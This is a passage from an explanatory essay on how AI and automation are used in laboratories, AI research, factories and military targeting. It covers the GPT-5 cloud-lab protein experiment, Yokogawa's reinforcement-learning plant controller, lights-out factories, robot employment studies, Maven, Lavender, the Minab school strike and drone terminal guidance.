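A laboratory can avoid much of A-Lab's difficulty by choosing a goal that is easy to measure. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI did this when they connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, where robots run experiments that customers send in by software. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins in a mixture of cell machinery and chemicals, without living cells. The test protein was a green fluorescent one, so the instruments could estimate how much each reaction had made from how brightly it glowed.

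GPT-5 analysed the data, proposed hypotheses and designed the next reactions. According to R&D World, automated carts then handled the liquids, incubated the samples and measured the fluorescence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, it took three rounds to beat the previous lowest cost of protein synthesis.

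*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the preprint by researchers at the two companies, reports a lowest cost of $422 per gram of protein. This is 40 percent below the previous best, which implies an earlier cost of about $700. The cost of the reagents fell by 57 percent, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27 percent. If the 40 and 27 percent figures describe the same mixture, the cost per litre fell by about 24 percent, and the rest of the saving per gram came from the higher protein yield.

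The baseline for GPT-5's campaign is earlier work by Meagan Olsen, which tested 1,231 combinations that people had designed by hand. GPT-5's campaign tested about 29 times as many. The result shows that a language model and a robotic laboratory together can beat a smaller human-designed search, but not how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices and how much from the larger number of reactions. A fairer test of the choices would give a team of biochemists, or ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the same robots and number of reactions.

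People also did more than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. They chose the problem, the protein and the measure of success, connected GPT-5 to the laboratory, and gave the model its tools and papers. Staff still handled reagents and helped improve the laboratory's procedures. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes the results as measurable but the limitations as significant. One limitation is that a mixture that makes a glowing test protein cheaply may not do the same for a protein intended as a medicine.

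Still, this is stronger evidence for letting machines choose experiments than A-Lab provides. A brighter sample is fairly good evidence of more protein, and another laboratory could check the result by mixing the best recipe itself. GPT-5 could also find a cheaper mixture even if it was wrong about why an earlier one worked.

### An AI agent at an X-ray instrument

A machine can also choose what to measure after people have made the sample. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes an AI agent called the AI X-ray scientist, which sets up X-ray experiments, runs them and changes its approach along the way. Arun Bansil of Northeastern University and his team developed it with the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California and presented it in the July 2026 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

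Being able to change course is useful at a facility like this because visiting scientists get limited hours on the instrument. If a crystal is badly aligned, an agent that follows a fixed script may waste the session measuring nothing of interest. But to change course, the agent has to interpret readings as they arrive, and misinterpreting them could waste just as much time. Northeastern describes the system as a first step towards self-driving laboratories, with AI doing the routine work and people concentrating on the larger questions.

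### When the experiments are in AI research

AI companies now use AI agents in their own research. An agent can write code, test a model, read the result and decide what to try next, without robots or chemicals. Training a large model can take months, but many smaller experiments finish in minutes, so the pressure to drop human review is greater than in a laboratory that has to wait for a furnace.

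In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings, and they might overrate Claude's part in the work. The increase is big enough that the way Anthropic does research has probably changed, but the 26 percent figure is much less reliable.

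In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene.

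Both companies were measuring themselves, but Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

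Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard to please when somebody else answers it differently. The models have also improved since then. But the test measured whether people who know a question well accept the answer, which the companies' figures leave out. An agent can lead a large share of the work, writing the code and running the experiments, and still produce a result that an expert would reject.

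This is much the same pattern as in chemistry. Agents do best when the result is a number that people have already agreed to trust, such as the brightness of a sample or a program's running time. In open-ended research, somebody has to decide which measurement would answer the question, and then whether the answer is convincing. A company that counts completed experiments will see progress on tasks with an agreed measure long before it learns much about its progress in open-ended research.

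### What is known about laboratory jobs

Very little good evidence exists on how AI affects the number or quality of laboratory jobs. For several months, one paper seemed to provide it. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large American company discover 44 percent more materials. He also reported that most of the scientists had become less satisfied with their work. Newspapers and economists cited the paper widely.

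In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The 44 percent figure and the finding about job satisfaction therefore can't be used as evidence, though MIT's statement doesn't show that AI has the opposite effects.

The remaining evidence is mostly what laboratories report about themselves. PNNL, the US government laboratory whose robot carries samples to a microscope, wants every experiment there to include some autonomy within five years. It describes the change as augmenting scientists, not replacing them, and one of its researchers talks of removing "mundane human interventions". This is an employer's statement of intent. It may well be sincere, but it includes no estimate of how many technicians the laboratory will need once robots do the mundane work.

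It is easier to observe which tasks people still do than how many jobs remain. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies, one robotic system mixes chemicals and dispenses the products, which scientists then analyse. In other laboratories, people look after the machines. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on laboratories that run around the clock. The students who work there no longer have to stand at the bench at three in the morning, but one of their new duties is to wake up and fix a robot when it gets stuck.

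## Factories that run with few or no workers

A factory makes the same product thousands of times, while every sample in a laboratory may be different, so engineers can more easily leave a factory's machines unattended. Some factories ran for long stretches with almost nobody inside well before today's AI, so an empty factory floor is poor evidence that AI makes the decisions.

### Three layers of factory decisions

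Factory decisions fall into three layers: moving and checking parts, running the process, and planning output and maintenance. Before AI, programs handled much of each layer by following rules engineers had written.

| Layer | What a fixed program does | What AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and checking parts | Repeats one path and expects every part in the same place | Finds parts lying at any angle and learns to recognise faults from examples |
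| Running the process | Corrects a temperature or level when it drifts from its target | Learns to balance several goals by trial and error |
| Planning output and maintenance | Replaces a tool after a set number of hours | Estimates from sensor readings when this particular tool will fail |

The supervisor with the rising vibration reading has to decide whether to stop the line and change the tool. Suppose that would cost $2,000, and a broken tool would cost $20,000. If changing the tool would certainly prevent the breakdown, stopping saves money on average whenever the chance of a breakdown is above 10 percent. A factory that follows a fixed rule changes every tool after the same number of hours, however worn it is. AI can estimate the chance that this particular tool will break, but people still have to supply the costs. A bad estimate can also be expensive, because the line will keep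 running if the software puts the chance at 5 percent when it is really 30.

### Inspection by camera

An engineer who programs an inspection camera the old way has to describe each fault, such as a dark line more than 2 millimetres long. With machine learning, she instead collects images of good and faulty parts, labels them and trains a program to tell them apart. The program then scores each new part for faults, and a robot removes any that score above a threshold.

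Somebody still has to choose the threshold for rejecting parts. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 parts a day, 100 of them faulty, and loses $5 for every good part it rejects.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty parts caught | 98 | 90 |
| Faulty parts shipped | 2 | 10 |
| Good parts rejected | 198 | 20 |
| Daily cost if a shipped fault costs $200 | $1,390 | $2,100 |
| Daily cost if a shipped fault costs $50 | $1,090 | $600 |

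The strict threshold is cheaper if a shipped fault costs $200, and the lenient one if it costs $50. The program can't learn from images what a shipped fault costs, however many it is given. With the strict threshold, two-thirds of the rejected parts are good, so the plant has a reason to keep an inspector to recheck the rejects.

AI that learns from examples also favours large plants. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, point out that training a vision system is a large fixed cost, which a plant spreads over everything it makes. A system that costs $200,000 to train adds 20 cents to the cost of each part if the plant makes a million of them, but $20 if it makes 10,000.

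### A chemical plant's learning controller

In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR announced that AI had run a chemical plant for 35 days. The AI controlled one part of the plant, a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points (Yokogawa, 2022).

Much of the plant already ran on conventional controllers. The standard kind, called PID control, sets a valve according to the gap *e* between a target and a measurement:

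u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The three terms respond to how large the gap is, how much of it has built up over time and how fast it is changing, and engineers choose a constant for each. This works well for keeping one quantity at one target, but the column had two valves and two competing goals. Operators wanted to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could upset the balance, so they adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support.

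Yokogawa replaced this manual work with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. For the column, a reward might add points for using waste heat and subtract points when the liquid strays from its target. Engineers then define good operation instead of specifying how to move the valves. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, considers reward design the key to the method.

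Trial and error on a working column could ruin the product or cause an accident, so the program learned on a simulator. Engineers then compared its choices with past records and live data. For six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the program moved the valves itself, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and safety systems still active. Operators no longer approved each setting ("in the loop") but supervised the program ("on the loop") and could switch it off at any time.

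On the old schedule, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in those 35 days. Control Global reports that they never had to take over and that all the product met specification. The operators were nervous, though. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an employee recalls several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators have since become comfortable with it, and staff say they can learn new techniques by watching it.

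The plant, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials, has used the controller for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not cover the whole plant. Yokogawa also says the same AI model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, but its later case study describes a new version starting after the shutdown in early 2022.

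All these figures come from the company that sells the controller and the customer that uses it. Four years of routine use is still good evidence that it works on this column, because ENEOS would have little reason to keep a controller that spoiled its butadiene. It is weaker evidence about other plants, because ENEOS chose a process that conventional control couldn't handle, and its production manager advises against replacing conventional controllers where they already work well.

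### Three famous lights-out factories

The Japanese company Fanuc uses robots to build robots at a factory near Mount Fuji. The best-known claim about the factory, which *No lights, no workers* (Lam, 2025) traces to CNN Money, is that by 2003 it ran unsupervised for up to a month and made about 50 robots a day. *The last one turns off the lights* (Hannover Messe, 2025) attributes the 30-day figure to the operators and adds that people regularly inspect the equipment. Manufacturing Dive says only that the factory reportedly runs for a month "without much human input".

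The claim is plausible because the robots are standardised products and Fanuc knows its own machines well. But the claim is more than twenty years old, and Fanuc benefits from it because the company sells factory robots. If the claim is true, it shows how far fixed automation can go without today's AI.

At Philips's factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, more than 120 robots assemble and inspect electric shavers. Manufacturing Dive describes a fully automated factory that needs fewer than 10 workers for quality assurance. Hannover Messe describes a "largely dark production line" and a small team that does the final checks. These claims are quite different, since a site can have one nearly empty line and many other employees. Neither account cites Philips. Their claim about assembly and inspection is credible, but they don't give the number of people who maintain the robots, deliver materials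 or plan production.

The strongest claims are about the smartphone factory that Xiaomi opened in Changping, a district of Beijing, in 2024. Lam reports that it operates around the clock "without any human presence", and Hannover Messe says it makes a phone every three seconds without human involvement. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, claimed less in a video, saying that the factory has 11 production lines and that "100% of the key processes are automated". Xiaomi decides which processes are key, and people could still do the others.

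The three-second figure also seems to describe the factory's capacity. Lam gives that capacity as 10 million phones a year, which is one every 3.2 seconds if the lines never stop. Neither article reports how many phones the factory actually makes, how long the lines run unattended or how many people maintain them.

Xiaomi also claims more for AI than Fanuc or Philips does. Lei, its chief executive, says the factory's software can identify and solve problems and help to improve production. That would put AI in the process and planning layers, but the evidence is his own statement.

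### Why most plants are sparse and not empty

Hannover Messe says most such sites are "lights-sparse": people come in for maintenance, setting up machines, audits and exceptions. Exceptions are a particular problem because they add up across a line. Suppose a line has 100 stations, and each jams at random about once every 1,000 hours. Somewhere on the line there will be a jam about every 10 hours. If only a person can clear a jam, the chance of running for *t* hours without needing anybody is

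P = e^(−nt/m)

where *n* is the number of stations and *m* is the average number of hours between jams at each one. A single machine has a 99 percent chance of getting through a 10-hour night, but the whole line has only a 37 percent chance. For an even chance of running for 30 days, each station would have to jam no more than about once in 12 years. Robots that clear some of their own jams would make this easier, but every remaining kind of jam still needs a technician.

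Factories often start by letting individual machines run unattended at night. Manufacturing Dive describes a company whose operators start semi-automatic cutting machines in the last hour or two of a shift and let them run unsupervised until morning. The company gets more output, and the operators avoid night shifts.

Each time a factory changes products, somebody has to adapt the machines. *The 'Dark Factory' Myth* (Nieves, 2026) lists tasks that remain hard to automate, including installing flexible components, dealing with unexpected defects and adjusting a process during a product launch. Nieves runs a robotics company and favours keeping people involved, but his list is consistent with the factories above, which make shavers, phones and industrial robots, all standardised products. A plant that makes small batches of many different things has much less to gain from running without workers.

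According to Manufacturing Dive, many lights-out factories in China and Japan were new, while American firms would mostly have to convert plants designed for human workers. American firms tend to automate gradually, partly because each step has to pay for itself. Manufacturing Dive found no fully automated plant in the United States.

Tesla tried to automate faster, but in 2018, while struggling to increase production of its Model 3 car, it removed a complicated conveyor system and gave some automated work back to people. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation a mistake and said that humans were underrated. Toyota also returned some work to people, but to preserve their craft skills. Tesla's problem was unreliable robots and conveyors, so it is weak evidence about AI. The company did not give up on automation, and Manufacturing Dive reports that it now claims 90 percent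 automation at its Nevada plant.

### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counts industrial robots whether or not they use AI. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number in use in 2025 at 5 million, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
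|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |

China alone accounted for 59 percent of installations. IFR expects factories worldwide to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

China's lead is partly due to its size. According to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), South Korea has the most robots for its workforce, with 1,066 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, followed by Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469. The world average is 152. Even South Korea has more than nine employees for every robot. These figures count machines that move parts, and a plant could add a thousand of them without automating any of its planning.

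### What robots did to employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose task model weighs the jobs that automation removes against those it creates, measured how robots affected American workers in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). To separate this effect from other changes in local economies, they used data on how quickly 19 industries adopted robots in other countries between 1990 and 2007. They combined this with data on where those industries employed people in the United States, according to NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*. An area with many car workers, for instance, counted as highly exposed if foreign car makers were adopting robots quickly. A local slump might itself lead firms to buy robots, and using foreign adoption reduces the risk of mistaking such a slump for an effect of the robots.

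Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Each robot replaced about 3.3 workers nationally, according to MIT News. MIT Sloan puts the local loss at about six workers per robot and the national total at about 400,000 jobs. The loss per robot is smaller nationally because robots make goods cheaper, which creates some demand for workers elsewhere.

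Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues made a similar comparison of German local labour markets in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). Robots reduced manufacturing employment there too, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Workers who already had factory jobs tended to stay with their employers and take on new tasks. The burden fell mostly on young people entering work, who found fewer openings in manufacturing.

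The results for China look more like the American ones. In *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang used household surveys and found that workers more exposed to robots were less likely to be employed and earned less per hour, especially if they had less education. Those who stayed employed worked longer hours.

Labour shortages from Germany's ageing workforce may explain part of the difference. Germany's works councils and training system also make it easier for firms to move employees to other tasks, and many of its manufacturers export, so lower costs can bring in orders from abroad. In China, robots arrived in factories with many less-educated workers in routine jobs, who had fewer alternatives. The studies cannot show how much each factor matters, because each covers only one country and they don't all measure the same outcome. All three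 also concern industrial robots in general, and the American data end in 2007, so their estimates are not forecasts of how many jobs AI will remove.

### Early losses from industrial AI

The best evidence on AI in factories comes from a mandatory survey by the US Census Bureau. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used it sparingly. Cost was the most common obstacle, followed by difficulty finding a use for AI. The survey predates the spread of language models, so adoption is probably higher now, but it covered the kinds of AI that inspect parts, schedule production and plan maintenance.

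At first, plants that used more AI were less productive. McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's uses of AI into an index and compared plants of similar size, industry, equipment and management. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index produced 1.33 percent less from the same inputs.

Better-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the loss. McElheran and colleagues therefore also used differences in AI adoption linked to whether plant managers reported a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. This method gives a loss of 44 percent for the same increase in AI use. The raw estimate is −0.587 on a logarithmic scale, and e^(−0.587) is 0.56, so a plant would keep 56 percent of its productivity. (In an April 2025 version of the paper, McElheran and colleagues gave the loss as about 60 percentage points, probably the same estimate before conversion.)

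The 44 percent figure applies only to plants whose adoption depended on having the expertise, and McElheran and colleagues don't treat it as typical. It is also valid only if that expertise affects productivity solely through AI. The study controls for management practices and the share of employees with degrees, but plants with this expertise could differ in other ways, so the estimated size of the early loss is less believable than its existence.

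Several changes inside the plants are consistent with such a loss. Adopters had more half-finished goods waiting between steps, bought more robots and cut staff. A learning program can also reduce output directly while it tries settings that turn out worse than the old ones, which is one reason Yokogawa trained its controller on a simulator.

Results improved with time. Among younger plants, labour productivity grew about 2 percent more between 2017 and 2021 in those one standard deviation higher on the index. Greater AI use was also associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. Economists call this pattern of an initial fall followed by a rise a J-curve. But the later gains were measured only among firms that survived, so they may make adoption look safer than it was.

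Older plants lost the most productivity after adopting AI. They also did less to track performance and keep everyone aware of production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that abandoning such practices accounts for roughly half of the older plants' productivity loss, up from about a third in the April version of the paper. Workers on the floor had used those routines to report problems to managers, and the plants gave up the routines before AI could compensate.

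## Military decisions from target lists to attacks

Armed forces divide an attack into steps. American officers learn six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software now does very different things in each. Suppose an officer watching a drone feed wants to strike a vehicle that she thinks is carrying rockets.

| Step | What has to happen | What software does now | Its role |
|---|---|---|---|
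| Find | Notice the vehicle among everything the sensors record | Labels objects in video and satellite images | Sorts |
| Fix | Establish what it is and exactly where | Puts video, radar and intercepted signals on one map | Sorts |
| Track | Follow it as it moves | Matches the vehicle from one image to the next | Sorts |
| Target | Decide whether to strike, and with what | Suggests targets and ranks the available weapons | Recommends |
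| Engage | Fire and guide the weapon | Steers some drones at the end of their flight and fires some defensive guns | Decides, in some weapons |
| Assess | Find out what the strike did | Stores images and damage reports | Sorts |

This cycle suits targets that move. Bases, bunkers and other fixed sites usually go on a list long before a war, and staff check them again shortly before a strike. An error made when a site is added can therefore remain on the list for years, and a missile may be sent to the wrong place even if every later step is carried out correctly.

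### Maven and the smaller targeting cell

The best-documented decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when American drones and satellites were recording far more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

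Maven gathers data from many sources onto one map. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition programs draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and an analyst checks the label. An officer can then select the target, compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could reach it, choose one and order the strike, all in the same program. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

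*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Many officers regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American history.

The 20 people did this in exercises, which started with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. The exercises did not test whether the staff would notice a school among the targets. The figure measures how efficiently a staff can move a target from detection to firing, but it is little evidence of how often the target is the right one. It also comes from interviews with the people who built and used the system, although Probasco's team watched one development exercise.

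Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting the targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. If a cell of 20 people did that, they could spend a combined average of 72 seconds on each decision.

Air Force Times cites a 2024 report that put the accuracy of Maven's image recognition at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. Soldiers told Probasco that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, and that they worked with its developers to improve it. Newer versions are reportedly much better. Even a mediocre detector can save time by showing analysts where to look first, as long as they check its labels and somebody still considers the images it left unlabelled.

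Large language models now also summarise documents, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. That is plausible for data collection, which the founding director of Project Maven said once took 97 percent of staff's time. But if the pace of strikes also rises, it is harder to believe that the thinking staff did in the remaining 3 percent will stay as rigorous.

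### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used two systems in Gaza that come closer to writing the target list. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender reportedly marks people as potential targets. Much of what is publicly known about them comes from Yuval Abraham's reporting for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*.

*A mass assassination factory* (Abraham, 2023) quotes an interview in which Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that his forces used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 2021 war, he said, a machine produced 100 a day, and his forces attacked half of them. At that pace, the machine would produce 730 times as many targets in a year as the forces had before.

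Abraham's *Lavender* (2024) relies on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man. The officers said the military authorised wide use of the system after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding it right about 90 percent of the time.

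If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the entire list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. In 20 seconds, an officer can check that the software's suggestion isn't absurd, but can't test whether a man belongs to an armed group.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine every target independently. The denial is hard to accept in full because an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said in a 2023 public lecture that machine learning had helped find unknown Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. But nobody outside the military has audited Lavender, and the figures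 of 20 seconds of review per target and a 10 percent error rate both come from unnamed officers. The accounts of review differ partly because the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing practice, and officers can skip a required examination when the list is long.

### AI in the 2026 Iran war

American officials had publicly tied Maven to particular strikes before the war with Iran. After the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calls this the first such declaration about individual American strikes.

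The Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, was much larger. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. That averages to about one target every 86 seconds, though staff had listed many of the fixed sites well beforehand. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that AI helped his staff process information and said that people made the final decisions.

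The role of language models is much less clear. Anthropic's Claude, the subject of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use, was built into Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Semafor reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents. Both accounts could be loosely true if Claude helped to rank sites that people had listed years before. The use of AI at scale is well documented, but the number of targets that a machine proposed first and the time people spent on each target are not.

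### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school compound in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and Just Security notes that the same block still contained buildings used by the Guard's navy, which were lawful targets.

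The earliest accounts suggested that the targeting information was out of date. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that a preliminary inquiry found the United States had probably carried out the strike because of an intelligence error on the target list. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays details from a Bloomberg investigation in September. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry.

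As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the Pentagon had released its findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been almost complete for months, and that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, intended to withhold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest. Officially, the investigation was still going on. A House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to hand over the report, but the 30 days wouldn't start until the Pentagon declared the investigation finished.

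No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school or mistook it for a base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target. Officials speaking anonymously described an indirect role for AI. They told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that much of the work of preparing target lists, which could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, took minutes.

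Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven probably did work as designed, but the staff had relied on it for a check that it apparently did not yet perform. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found inconsistencies.

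In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blames the people who built the target list over decades. His sources said that reviewers would have looked at the site again in the day or two before the attack, and could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something seemed odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked. He argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since even an internet search turned up the school.

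The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People made the original error, and the rush to finish the list with Maven's help left them less chance to find it. Staff with more time might still have missed it, as earlier reviews had.

Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, the people most likely to ask about schools, by 90 percent. These teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up lists of sites that nobody may strike (Michigan Public, 2026). No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. If a tenth of the reviewers faced ten times as many targets, each would have a hundred times as many to check.

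A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the work of the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report.

### Drones that steer themselves at the end

Maven and Lavender affect decisions hours or days before an attack. In Ukraine, software is now also used in the final seconds of an attack. Both sides fly small explosive drones that pilots steer by watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer interrupts the radio link between pilot and drone by overwhelming the signal with noise.

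A jammer has an advantage over a drone's pilot because it is closer to the drone. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone, and an equally powerful jammer is on a vehicle 100 metres from it. The jammer's signal is then 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone. The drone also has to fly low at the end of its flight, where hills and trees block the pilot's signal. A stronger transmitter helps only a little, so designers put the guidance on board the drone.

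In the simplest version, the pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target and marks it on her screen. A small computer on the drone then keeps the marked patch of the image centered in the view until impact, even if the radio fails. The pilot still chooses the target, and the computer carries out only the last part of her decision.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 or 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit uses an average of nearly seven drones per hit without autonomous guidance and between one and two with it. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services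 Institute, a British defence research institute, report a somewhat higher success rate for ordinary piloted drones, with 20 to 40 percent reaching their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front.

These are estimates from the field. No one has published a trial comparing the same drones against the same targets with jammers on and off, and weather and faulty parts also bring down drones. The gain from onboard guidance is believable because it doesn't depend on the radio link that jammers block, but its size probably varies a lot along the front. A strike also counts as a hit if the drone reaches the object it was tracking, even if that object was the wrong target.

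With onboard guidance, the pilot loses her last chance to stop the attack. If the link has dropped and a child walks up to the vehicle, she cannot turn the drone away and may not see the child. The tracker can also switch from the marked vehicle to a similar object beside it. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

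Armies can overcome jamming without making drones autonomous, at least over short distances. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and commands, so jammers can't block them, and the pilot keeps control until impact. However, the fibre adds weight, limits the range and can break.

### Guns that fire at incoming missiles

Armed forces have for decades used defensive systems that automate more of the decision than most attack drones do. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx, a ship's gun, identifies approaching threats and fires at them without a human command. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 2 kilometres in under seven seconds, so a sailor who took five seconds to read the display and press a button would leave the gun less than two seconds to stop it.

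The decision is also narrower than the one about the vehicle. The gun protects one ship against objects flying fast towards it, and very few harmless objects do that. Missiles carry no people, so the main danger to people comes from mistaking an aircraft for a missile, as when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

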